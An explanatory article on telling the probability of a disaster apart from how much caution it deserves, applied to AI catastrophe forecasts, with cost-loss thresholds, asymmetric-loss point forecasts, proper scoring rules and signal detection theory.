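# Probability and caution in judgments of AI risk

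## What is the difference between how likely a disaster is and how much caution it deserves?

The probability of a disaster is a judgment based on evidence. How much caution it deserves depends on that probability, but also on how bad the disaster would be and what people would have to give up to guard against it. For example, most people who insure a house against fire think a fire is very unlikely, and buying the insurance does not imply that they expect one.

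The distinction matters in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers believe that future systems could kill everyone or strip humanity of control over its future, and others find this far-fetched. People on both sides quote a single number, p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The number is only a probability, but listeners often hear it as a demand for action. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many readers took the figure for a blunder or for marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

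### Credence, base rate and calibration

A credence is a person's degree of belief that something is true or will happen, written as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* contrasts this with all-or-nothing belief. For example, Sophia believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria, but she can also believe it at least twice as strongly as she believes that Vienna will be sunny tomorrow. The odds at which she would bet on a claim roughly measure how strongly she believes it.

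A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If frost came on 5 of the last 100 January nights, the base rate is 5%. A credence about frost tonight may start at 5% and then rise well above it if the sky is clear and the wind has dropped.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster says "10%" on a thousand occasions, the event happens on about a hundred of them. A single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy judged forecasts by whether they match what the forecaster really thinks, whether they match what then happens (which includes calibration), and whether they benefit the people who have to make decisions. Only the benefit depends on what those people stand to lose.

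### The cost-loss rule

Choosing an action based on a probability requires a loss function, a rule that measures how bad each possible error or outcome is. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* describes one for doctors. It assigns a number to each combination of a patient's condition and a possible action, and that number can cover medical harm, money, distress or a missed opportunity. A doctor who knew the condition for certain would choose the action with the smallest loss. Since she doesn't, she multiplies an action's loss under each possible condition by the probability of that condition and adds the results. The sum is the action's expected loss, and the best action is the one with the smallest expected loss.

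In the simplest case, there is one possible disaster and one precaution against it. Taking the precaution means losing C whether or not the disaster happens. Doing nothing means losing L if the disaster happens and nothing if it doesn't.

| | Disaster comes | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of the disaster. Taking the precaution has an expected loss of pC + (1 − p)C, which is just C. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pL + (1 − p) × 0, which is pL. The precaution is the better choice when pL is greater than C, or, dividing both sides by L, when

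p > C/L.

If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the disaster is above C/L, the action threshold. If C is larger than L, the threshold is above 1, so the precaution isn't worth taking even if the disaster is certain.

Meteorologists have long used this rule to work out the value of forecasts. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies it to a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane. C is the cost of evacuation, and L includes human suffering as well as money. If C is a tenth of L, the governor should evacuate once the probability of a hit passes 10%. She can therefore order the evacuation while correctly believing that the hurricane will probably miss.

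Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and the disaster would cost 100. The threshold is then 1/100, or 1%. The table compares the precaution's cost with the expected loss from doing nothing for three people with different credences.

| Credence | Expected loss if L = 100 | Acts? | Expected loss if L = 1,000 | Acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | yes | 200 | yes |
| 2% | 2 | yes | 20 | yes |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | no | 5 | yes |

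When L is 100, the threshold for taking the precaution is 1%. People who put the probability of disaster at 2% and 20% both act, although their estimates differ tenfold, while a person at 0.5% does not. If L rises to 1,000, the threshold drops to 0.1% and the person at 0.5% acts too, though her forecast has not changed. Anyone who watched only her behaviour might wrongly conclude that she now thought the disaster more likely. Large stakes still do not justify every precaution, since a person at 0.05% would decline even when L is 1,000.

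Someone with no forecast can use the base rate as p. Protecting a crop from frost might cost 1 a night, against a loss of 10 if frost strikes an unprotected field. The threshold is then 10%, so if frost comes on 5% of nights, the farmer never protects and loses 0.5 a night on average, whereas protecting every night would cost 1. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, describes the smaller of these two expenses as the best a user can do from past frequencies alone. A perfect forecast would cut the average expense to 0.05 a night, since the farmer would pay for protection only on frosty nights. But if protection cost 0.4 a night, the threshold would be 4%, and the same 5% base rate would be a reason to protect every night.

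Medicine needs a more general rule, because a treatment can help the sick and harm the healthy. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. The doctor is indifferent when pB = (1 − p)H, which gives a treatment threshold of p = H/(H + B). The physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced this model, and *The threshold model revisited* builds on it. The cost-loss rule is the special case in which B = L − C, the net gain from having taken the precaution if disaster strikes, and H = C, the loss if it does not, so the threshold becomes C/L. Thresholds can be very low or very high. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung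 cancer before they start chemotherapy.

### Same odds, different actions

Two people can agree on the probability of a disaster and still make different choices about precautions. In an example from *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), the chance of rain is 10%, so users whose cost-loss ratio (the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent) is below 10% should protect themselves and the rest should not. Neither group has made a mistake, and more meteorological research would not bring them to the same decision.

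Two people can agree on how likely a disaster is and disagree about whether to risk it, and sometimes one of them is plainly wrong. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two of the people closest to him. Any sane passenger would refuse, even though he is 99% confident that the car would make it, because the most risk he would accept to save five minutes is far below 1%. A passenger who agreed that the risk was 1% and told the driver to go ahead would be right about the probability but wrong about what the lives are worth.

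People who disagree about the odds can also act alike. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, studied formulas for merging two assessments of the same yes/no question. Given reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas returned values from 0.55 to 0.86. If the threshold for acting is one half, all of these values lead to the same decision, so the difference would not show up in a record of decisions. At a threshold of 0.7, the formulas no longer all lead to the same decision.

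Two people who each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% may disagree about pausing AI development because one thinks the delay would hold back medical advances that would save a great many lives, while the other thinks it would do little harm. Two others may both want compulsory safety tests, though one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 40%. So when someone rejects a proposed precaution, it helps to find out why. Evidence about AI can answer the objection if they think the chance of catastrophe is negligible, but not if they accept the probability and think the precaution's downsides are too great.

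### Two confusions

People confuse how likely a disaster is with how much caution it deserves. Some raise their probability estimate to justify caution, as in the claim that human extinction would be so terrible that the chance of AI causing it must be at least 10%. The severity of extinction is a good reason to take precautions even at a low probability, and it may be a good reason to study the danger closely, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

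Others dismiss caution because past frequencies are low. They argue, for example, that spending money to prevent a global AI catastrophe is a waste because no AI system has ever caused one. The record is evidence about p, the probability of a catastrophe, and perhaps strong evidence. But whether the money is wasted depends on whether p is below C/L, the cost of prevention divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and this argument includes neither C nor L.

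What a number means can even change as people repeat it. During the Second World War, some physicists on the American bomb project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck. In her 1959 account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he says he would have stopped if the chance had proved greater than about three in a million, which is a threshold for action. By the cost-loss rule, this would mean he thought the end of the world about 330,000 times worse than abandoning the bomb. Yet he also told Buck it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the risk.

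Buck added that the calculated figure came out slightly below the threshold, and from then on people treated the threshold as an estimate. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley cited three in a million as the probability itself. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* omits the threshold and says Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million, a figure nine times smaller than Buck's.

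Long before Buck's article, Bethe (1946) judged the existing bombs safe "by enormous margins" but called a fresh, detailed check "absolutely essential" before any test of an improved design. A check takes a few physicists some weeks, so it can be worth doing even when the probability of disaster is very close to zero.

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", which PC Gamer quotes him defining as the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligent system. The constant is an estimate, whereas Compton's own famous number was, on the earliest account, a limit. A company that calculated its Compton constant would still have to say what value would make it stop.

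### What the rule takes for granted

The table of costs has C in both boxes of its top row, which means the precaution removes all of the danger. Many real precautions remove only part of it, so the disaster must be more likely for them to be worth the same cost.

The rule also requires known costs. Palmer and Richardson acknowledge that measuring the value of a forecast means assuming that L can, in principle, take a numerical value, even when it includes human suffering. That is a strong assumption in public policy, where costs have many dimensions, some cannot be observed, and a measure's cost to a politician may be quite different from its cost to the public. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) leaves the ratio open. The analyst tries ratios from 0.01 to 0.99 and reports where the policy stops being better than doing nothing, for example when its cost exceeds about 0.43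 of the cost of the bad outcome. Readers can then apply their own values, which may differ enormously for human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write expected loss as the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens, and add that this equation assigns no agreed value to humanity's future.

The rule compares C/L with p, a probability that the user must be able to take at face value. If a forecaster says 10% but the event follows three times in ten, a user with a threshold of 20% will do nothing when she should act. For this reason, *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) ties the C/L threshold to a perfectly calibrated forecast and does not use it directly as a trigger for treating real roads.

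Road forecasters can check many past forecasts against whether ice formed. Nobody can do that for the end of humanity, and it is often unclear what event the probability refers to. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a single extinction probability is informative only when its time horizon, its definition of the outcome, its assumptions about how people deploy AI and its evidence are clear. Two people who both say 10% may be forecasting different events over different periods, and therefore have different losses in mind.

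## What number should a forecaster report when one kind of error costs more?

Two forecasters with identical beliefs about an event can still report different numbers when asked for a point forecast, a single number that replaces a range of possibilities and their probabilities. To choose that number, a forecaster has to decide which errors she most wants to avoid. The best number therefore depends on both her beliefs and her loss function.

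### Four answers from the same beliefs

Suppose a garage owner has ordered a part from overseas and thinks it will take 3, 5, 12, 30 or 75 days to arrive, with a 20% chance of each. He has to plan around one number.

If his loss is the square of the error, the best number is the mean, 25 days. Squaring makes large errors count heavily, so the possible 75-day wait pulls the forecast up. If his loss is the size of the error, the best number is the median, 12 days. Raising the forecast from 12 to 13 would bring it a day closer to two of the five possibilities and move it a day further from the other three.

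Under both of these loss functions, a part that comes five days early is as bad as one that comes five days late. But suppose the port charges $9 a day to store a part that arrives before the garage is ready, while each day spent waiting for a late part costs $1. This is an asymmetric loss, meaning that an error in one direction costs more than an equal error in the other. The best number is now 3 days, which costs $22 on average, while planning on 12 costs $45.

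Three days is the 10% quantile (or 10th percentile) of the owner's forecast, the earliest day by which there is at least a 10% chance that the part has arrived. If early arrivals count nine times as much but the loss grows with the square of the error, the best number is 9 days, the 10% expectile. At the expectile, the total distance to the early possibilities, multiplied by nine, equals the total distance to the late ones. A forecast of 9 days misses the two early possibilities by 6 and 4 days, which makes 90 after multiplying by nine, and the three late ones by 3, 21 and 66 days, which also makes 90. If the longest possible wait were 96 days instead of 75, the expectile would rise to 10 days, while the quantile would stay at 3.

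| Loss | Best single number | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the error | 25 days | mean |
| Size of the error | 12 days | median |
| Size of the error, times nine if the part is early | 3 days | 10% quantile |
| Square of the error, times nine if the part is early | 9 days | 10% expectile |

The owner believes the same thing in every row.

Expectiles are the least familiar of the four, and statisticians have complained that they lack an intuitive meaning. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) gives them one with an example from investing. An investor pays a fixed amount for an uncertain return. The state takes half of any profit in tax and gives no relief for a loss, so a dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar gained. She should invest only if the expectile of her forecast at level one third is above the amount she pays.

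### Where the quantile comes from

Let a be the cost of each unit by which the outcome comes out above the forecast, and b the cost of each unit by which it comes out below. Let F(x) be the probability that the outcome is no higher than x. Now raise the forecast slightly from x. If the outcome lies above x, which has probability 1 − F(x), the change saves a per unit. Otherwise it adds b per unit. Raising the forecast is worthwhile as long as a(1 − F(x)) is greater than bF(x), and the best forecast is the point where the two are equal:

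F(x) = a/(a + b).

With a = 1 and b = 9, this is the 10% quantile. Setting a = b gives the median, and a = 9 and b = 1 gives the 90% quantile. Each small increase in x is a yes-or-no choice, worth making when the chance that the outcome lies above x exceeds b/(a + b). The doctor's treatment threshold, H/(H + B), has the same form because both decisions involve weighing the harm of acting wrongly against the benefit of acting rightly.

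Operations managers use this result to decide how much stock to hold. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order copies before knowing how many will sell, and the best order is a quantile of the forecast demand (Bruzda, 2016). Call centres have a similar problem, because a manager who forecasts too many calls pays idle staff, while one who forecasts too few gives poor service. In *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals*, Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera (2018) tried several ways of combining the forecasts of many models, including taking the highest, to represent a manager who strongly wants to avoid being short of staff, and taking the lowest, to represent one who only wants to cut labour costs.

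In economics the idea goes back to Clive Granger. Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, a reprint of a 1969 paper, objected that forecasters usually assumed squared error, which treats errors in both directions alike, although real business costs are often lopsided. As a rough remedy, he suggested adding a constant to the usual prediction. Thirty years after the original paper, Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, wrote that the vast majority of forecast work still used squared error, largely because it made the mathematics easy. He pointed out that arriving ten minutes early for a plane doesn't have the same consequences as arriving ten minutes late, and that a lecture room with 20 seats too many is a smaller problem than one with 20 too few.

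Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, showed that adjusting a forecast by a constant isn't enough in general. The best forecast under asymmetric loss is deliberately biased, meaning that it errs on one side on average, and the right amount of bias grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. If the forecast is bell-shaped and an error in one direction is nine times as bad as an equal error in the other, the best number lies 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, on the side where errors do less harm, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the distance from the mean.

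### Planning for an early arrival

Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before advanced AI arrives, and its forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of arrival by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2042. Suppose also that each year with advanced AI but no safeguards would be nine times as bad as each year with safeguards but no advanced AI. The best planning date is then 2031. The forecaster's median is still 2042, so she can tell ministers to prepare for 2031 and that advanced AI will probably not have arrived by then.

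If the ministers came to think the two errors equally bad, the planning date would go back to 2042 even though the evidence hadn't changed. The planning date can also move because the forecaster has become less sure. If she kept her median at 2042 but now saw a 10% chance of arrival by 2028, she should plan for 2028.

A planning date can mislead people when it is repeated without its explanation. Someone who hears that a government forecaster "says 2031" is likely to take it as the date she thinks most probable, or as her median, and conclude that she expects AI eleven years sooner than she does. A careful planner who takes 2031 for the median might then subtract a safety margin from a date that already includes one.

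The ninefold ratio also gives the best date only if each year of delay is equally bad. If having the safeguards five years late were far more than five times as bad as having them one year late, the best date would no longer be the 10th percentile.

### Saying which number is wanted

Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argued that it makes no sense to ask for a point forecast without specifying which kind, and then grade the answers with an arbitrary error measure. He illustrated this by simulating a very volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew exactly how the prices were generated and forecast the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Gneiting graded 100,000 forecasts from each of them with four common measures. Percentage error divides the error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast.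 Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician wins only on squared error, because the mean is the best forecast only for that measure. She loses to someone who says 0.05 every day on two of the other measures, and to someone who always says 5 on relative error. Gneiting then added a forecaster with the same knowledge who chose the best number for each measure separately, and this forecaster did at least as well as everyone else on every measure. For percentage error, the best forecast was a number barely above zero, whatever the market was doing. Yet businesses like percentage error, and about 45% of respondents in two surveys from 2006 and 2007 used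 it.

Gneiting proposes that anyone who requests a point forecast should either announce the loss function in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or the 10% quantile. If they name a quantity, they must also grade forecasts with a measure under which that quantity is the best answer. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by both squared error and percentage error. Gneiting called this an impossible task, since the best estimate differs between the two measures.

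Weather forecasters have faced the same problem. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, recounts that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for the next day's maximum temperature but had no policy on whether to report a mean, a median or something else. A team there chose a scoring rule based on which errors it thought the public would mind. It preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one 4°C error, which rules out absolute error. It also preferred a 9°C error and a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C, which rules out squared error. It settled on Huber loss, which penalises small errors by their square and large ones in proportion to their size.

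When nobody has specified which quantity a forecaster should report, a reader may try to infer it from the forecaster's record. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, proved that the loss function cannot be identified this way, because many loss functions lead to the same forecasts. But with a long series of forecasts and outcomes, one can estimate which quantile or expectile the forecaster has been reporting. Schmidt and colleagues did this for the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and a European weather centre's forecasts of rain in London, and found a tendency in both to exaggerate ahead of extreme events. Advanced AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can do the same for a forecaster who gives a single arrival date.

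### Putting the stakes into a probability

A probability can absorb the stakes in the same way as a date. Score a forecast q by squared error, with the outcome equal to 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't, but multiply the loss by w when it happens, on the grounds that underrating a real disaster is worse than overrating an imaginary one. A forecaster with credence p then has an expected loss of

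wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The value of q that makes this smallest is

q = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

With p = 10% and w = 9, the forecaster's best report is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9), or 50%. Her expected loss is 0.45 if she reports 50% and 0.738 if she reports the 10% she believes. The weight multiplies her odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. Gneiting proved more generally that when the loss is weighted by outcome, the best report is the honest report of someone who thinks the heavily weighted outcomes are more likely than the forecaster does.

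A reader who sees a report of 50% and knows that w is 9 can divide the odds by 9 to recover the forecaster's credence of 10%. Without knowing w, the reader can't tell whether the credence was 50% with no weighting, 10% with a weight of 9, or 1% with a weight of 99.

The serious mistake comes when a decision-maker takes the 50% as a plain probability. Suppose she has a precaution that costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 100, so her action threshold under the cost-loss rule is 20%. At a credence of 10% she should not take it, but she hears 50% and does. This counts the stakes twice, once in the forecaster's weight and again in her threshold. If her threshold were 5%, she would act on either number, so the double counting changes her decision only when the threshold lies between the credence and the inflated report. A forecaster who inflates the number to bring about caution makes a difference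 only in those same cases.

A forecaster can put all of the stakes in the report if the user leaves them out of the threshold. For a precaution with a 20% threshold, missing a disaster does 80 units of avoidable harm and taking the precaution needlessly does 20, so the forecaster should put a weight of 4 on the odds of disaster. A credence of 10% becomes a report of about 31%, and the user, who should act only above 50%, correctly does nothing. But the 31% suits only users with the same ratio of harms, and anyone else has to remove the weight before applying their own. Nearly everyone who hears "31%" will also think it describes how likely the disaster is. Psychologists have studied whether people make this kind of adjustment without noticing.

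### Proper scoring rules

The cure is a way of grading forecasts under which stating one's true credence gives the best expected score, known as a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is a common example. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, again counted as 1 or 0, without any extra weight. A forecaster with credence p who reports q can expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

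Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who has credence p and reports q expects a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on her report, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so she does best by reporting her actual credence. With a credence of 10%, she expects 0.09 if she reports 10%, 0.10 if she reports zero and 0.25 if she reports 50%.

Many reasonable-looking alternatives fail this test. Suppose the grade were the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with lower grades being better. A forecaster with a credence of 10% would expect a grade of 0.18 for saying 10% and only 0.10 for saying zero. She would do best to say zero, and so would anyone else with a credence below 50%. This grade again rewards reporting the median, and when an event has a 10% chance, the median outcome is that it doesn't happen.

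The Brier score is also connected to the cost-loss rule. Ehm and colleagues describe how to build it from the losses of individual forecast users, each with her own action threshold t. A user loses t if she acts and no disaster comes, and 1 − t if she doesn't act and one does. The Brier score is twice the average loss across users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Other distributions of thresholds give other proper scoring rules.

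The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, which is a problem for forecasts of catastrophes. A forecaster whose credence is 0.1% loses only about 0.00008 on average by saying 1%, but the difference changes the decision of anyone whose threshold for acting lies between the two. An evaluator who cares mostly about rare disasters can therefore use a scoring rule that gives more weight to users with low thresholds. That rule would penalize the false 1% more heavily, and the forecaster would still get the best expected score by reporting 0.1%. The extra weight has to go on the low thresholds, because weighting errors more heavily when the disaster happens would give forecasters a reason to shade their probabilities.

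### Giving the whole distribution

For a quantity such as an arrival date, the simplest solution is to report the whole distribution. Granger pointed out that each user can then work out the best number for her own losses, whereas the mean alone serves only users whose loss is squared error. From the forecast of advanced AI above, a planner who fears an early arrival can take 2031, one who considers errors in either direction equally bad can take 2042, and neither has to guess which error the forecaster was trying to avoid.

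This may be the only safe option for some of the quantities that matter most to people who worry about catastrophe. One such quantity is how bad things would be, on average, in the worst 10% of cases. Banks calculate this average for their losses and call it conditional value-at-risk. Gneiting proved that no loss function makes it always the best single number to report. A supervisor who asks a forecaster for this average alone therefore has no consistent way to grade the answer against what happens.

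People will keep asking for single numbers, if only because they are easier to print and remember, and Gneiting accepts that some decisions and reporting rules require them. For a yes-or-no event the difficulty mostly disappears, because a single probability gives the whole distribution. A forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks it warrants expensive precautions can report the 10% and separately say how low the chance would have to be before she stopped wanting them.

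## How can one tell good judgment from a readiness to raise the alarm?

Most warnings come without a probability. When a scientist says only that a volcano may erupt, or that a new AI model is unsafe, listeners can't tell whether she is warning them because she reads the evidence well or because she would rather give many false alarms than miss one disaster. Signal detection theory can measure her skill separately from her readiness to warn. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces one of the theory's main tools to the Second World War, when analysts used it to assess how well radar equipment distinguished enemy planes from random interference.

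### Skill and criterion

Suppose an inspector tests aircraft parts for cracks with a scanner that gives each part a score. Cracked parts tend to score higher, but some sound parts score higher than some cracked ones. A graph of how often each score occurs shows two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for sound parts and one for cracked parts. In the simplest version of the theory, the curves have the same width, and the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures discrimination, the ability to tell cracked parts from sound ones. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the scores are useless.

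The inspector also needs a criterion, the score at which she starts flagging parts. Flagging a cracked part is a hit, and passing one is a miss. Flagging a sound part is a false alarm, and passing one is a correct rejection. Lowering the criterion gives her more hits and more false alarms, because she flags more cracked parts and more sound ones.

Suppose the curve for sound parts is centred on 0 and the curve for cracked parts on 1.5, so that d′ is 1.5. An inspector who sets her criterion midway between them, at 0.75, flags 77% of cracked parts and 23% of sound ones. A colleague with the same scanner sets his at 0 and flags 93% of cracked parts and 50% of sound ones. The table shows the results if each checks 100,000 parts, of which 1% are cracked.

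| Criterion | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of flagged parts that are cracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 773 | 227 | 22,436 | 3.33% |
| 0 | 933 | 67 | 49,500 | 1.85% |

A manager who counted false alarms would prefer the woman, and one who counted missed cracks would prefer the man. Yet they are equally good at telling cracked parts from sound ones. Their records show this once someone works out d′ with the standard formula, which appears for example in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of how people overlook things in plain view:

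d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. Her rates give 0.75 − (−0.75), and his give 1.5 − 0, so both come to 1.5.

Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible criterion produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve from the radar work. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the inspector flags nothing, to the top right, where she flags everything. Both inspectors are on the same curve. A more skilled inspector would be on a curve that bows further towards the top left, and someone who guessed would be on the diagonal. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. For these two inspectors it is about 0.86, which means that either of them would score a randomly chosen cracked part higher than a randomly chosen sound part about 86%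 of the time.

An ROC curve plots an inspector's hit rate against their false alarm rate. Every such curve reaches the top right corner, where both rates are 100%, because any inspector can flag every part. Someone who does so will catch every crack, so a perfect hit rate is not evidence of skill unless we also know how many sound parts they passed.

### Where the criterion should be

The best criterion depends on the base rate and on the costs of the two errors. Let p be the base rate of cracks, B the net benefit of flagging a cracked part and H the net harm of flagging a sound one. For any score, the likelihood ratio is how many times more common that score is among cracked parts than among sound ones. The inspector should flag a part when

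likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (H/B).

This is the doctor's treatment threshold in another form. Acting is worthwhile once the odds of a crack exceed H/B. The odds after seeing a score are the base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The best criterion is therefore the score at which the probability of a crack reaches the action threshold.

With a base rate of 1%, (1 − p)/p is 99. If missing a crack does 99 times as much harm as flagging a sound part, the inspector should flag any part with a likelihood ratio above 1, which puts her criterion midway between the curves. Her colleague's criterion of 0 is best if missing a crack is about 305 times as bad as flagging a sound part. Both may be using the right criterion if they work for airlines where the relative harm of the two errors differs.

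If missing a crack is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion rises to about 2.28, and the inspector flags only 22% of the cracked parts. This is reasonable, though it may look negligent. If each false alarm costs 1, her errors over 100,000 parts cost about 8,900, compared with 10,000 for flagging nothing and about 24,700 for the midway criterion, which produces many false alarms because cracks are rare. When a disaster is both extremely rare and extremely costly, its rarity raises the best criterion and its cost lowers it, so an observer cannot infer from the severity alone that a good judge would warn often.

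People move their criterion when the base rate changes. In *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases in distinct cortical areas*, 82 volunteers in two experiments tried to detect stimuli they could barely feel. When the experimenters told them that a stimulus was more likely, they lowered their criterion by about 0.21 on average and reported more of the stimuli that were present.

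### Mammograms, blood tests and aircraft wings

In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, the classic account of how this applies to real decisions, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) argued that diagnosis can improve through better discrimination or through a criterion that better fits the base rate and the harm from each kind of error. They also argued that many professions neglect the criterion.

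In one mammography example, a radiologist who calls for further tests when the probability of cancer is above 5% catches 80 of every 100 cancers and alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. If she lowers the threshold to 2%, she catches 95 and alarms 50. The two thresholds give a d′ of 1.68 and 1.64, so she has become more cautious but no better at reading mammograms. General radiologists did get better when they rated each image on a checklist of features and saw a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. Their hit rate rose from 67% to 80% with the false alarm rate held at 20%.

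HIV testing is an example of failing to adjust the criterion. Swets and colleagues compared two blood tests with the same area under the curve, 0.97. One caught 95% of infections and flagged 17% of uninfected samples, while the other caught 92% and flagged 5%. The manufacturers had chosen these cut-offs for screening donated blood, where a false alarm only meant discarding a pint. They left the cut-offs unchanged when clinics began testing people, although a false alarm now meant telling a healthy person that she may have a fatal disease. Laboratories also used the same cut-offs for groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. By the formula, if the consequences of right and wrong results were the same for every group, the likelihood ratio needed to call a sample positive should have fallen from about 3,000 in the group with the lowest rate to about 1 in the group with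 the highest.

In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had 121 technicians inspect them for cracks with ultrasound. Their false alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%. Their skill also varied. The average area under the ROC curve was about 0.95 at the best bases and 0.55, barely better than guessing, at the worst. A technician with many false alarms might have been poor at telling cracked metal from sound metal, or might have reported cracks on weak evidence, and one could not tell which from the number of false alarms alone.

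A very good detector can also produce almost nothing but false alarms. The US Federal Aviation Administration considered a machine that would find 95% of plastic explosives in luggage and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. Its d′ would be about 3.3, more than twice that of the inspectors above. Yet analysts estimated that it would raise 5 million false alarms for every bomb it found, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags. Bombs are so rare that the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by the event, would be close to 100%.

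Separating skill from criterion requires counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Psychologists tested a rule for predicting violence on 618 men who had left a maximum-security hospital in Canada. The rule put 209 men in a high-risk group, of whom 115 committed a new violent offence, and 409 in a low-risk group, of whom 76 did. The hit rate was 60% (115 of the 191 who offended), the false alarm rate was 22% (94 of the 427 who did not) and d′ was about 1. Calculating the false alarm rate and d′ depends on counting the 333 low-risk men who committed no new violent offence, and people forget cases like these when they judge forecasters after a disaster.

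### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2009 an earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila killed 309 people. Three years later a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal, and Italy's supreme court confirmed their acquittal in 2015. By contrast, newspapers ran profiles praising the foresight of economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2008.

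Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. In detection theory terms, they are grading only the hit rate, which anyone can make perfect by warning every time.

The effect also occurs with numerical forecasts, not just yes-or-no warnings. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, which could represent losses. A third of the variation was predictable and the rest was noise. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance and forecast the mean given that knowledge. Another always forecast the long-run average, 0. The third, the "extremist", added 2.5 to the first forecaster's forecast every time. The table gives their average squared errors, where lower is better.

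| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist does ten times worse than the perfect forecaster overall but beats her on the largest outcomes. These outcomes are usually large partly because of noise, which nobody could have forecast. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast is 0.67 on average and the extremist's is 3.17, which is slightly closer. If most of the variation were predictable, the perfect forecaster would win on the extreme cases too, so the dilemma is worst when outcomes are hardest to predict.

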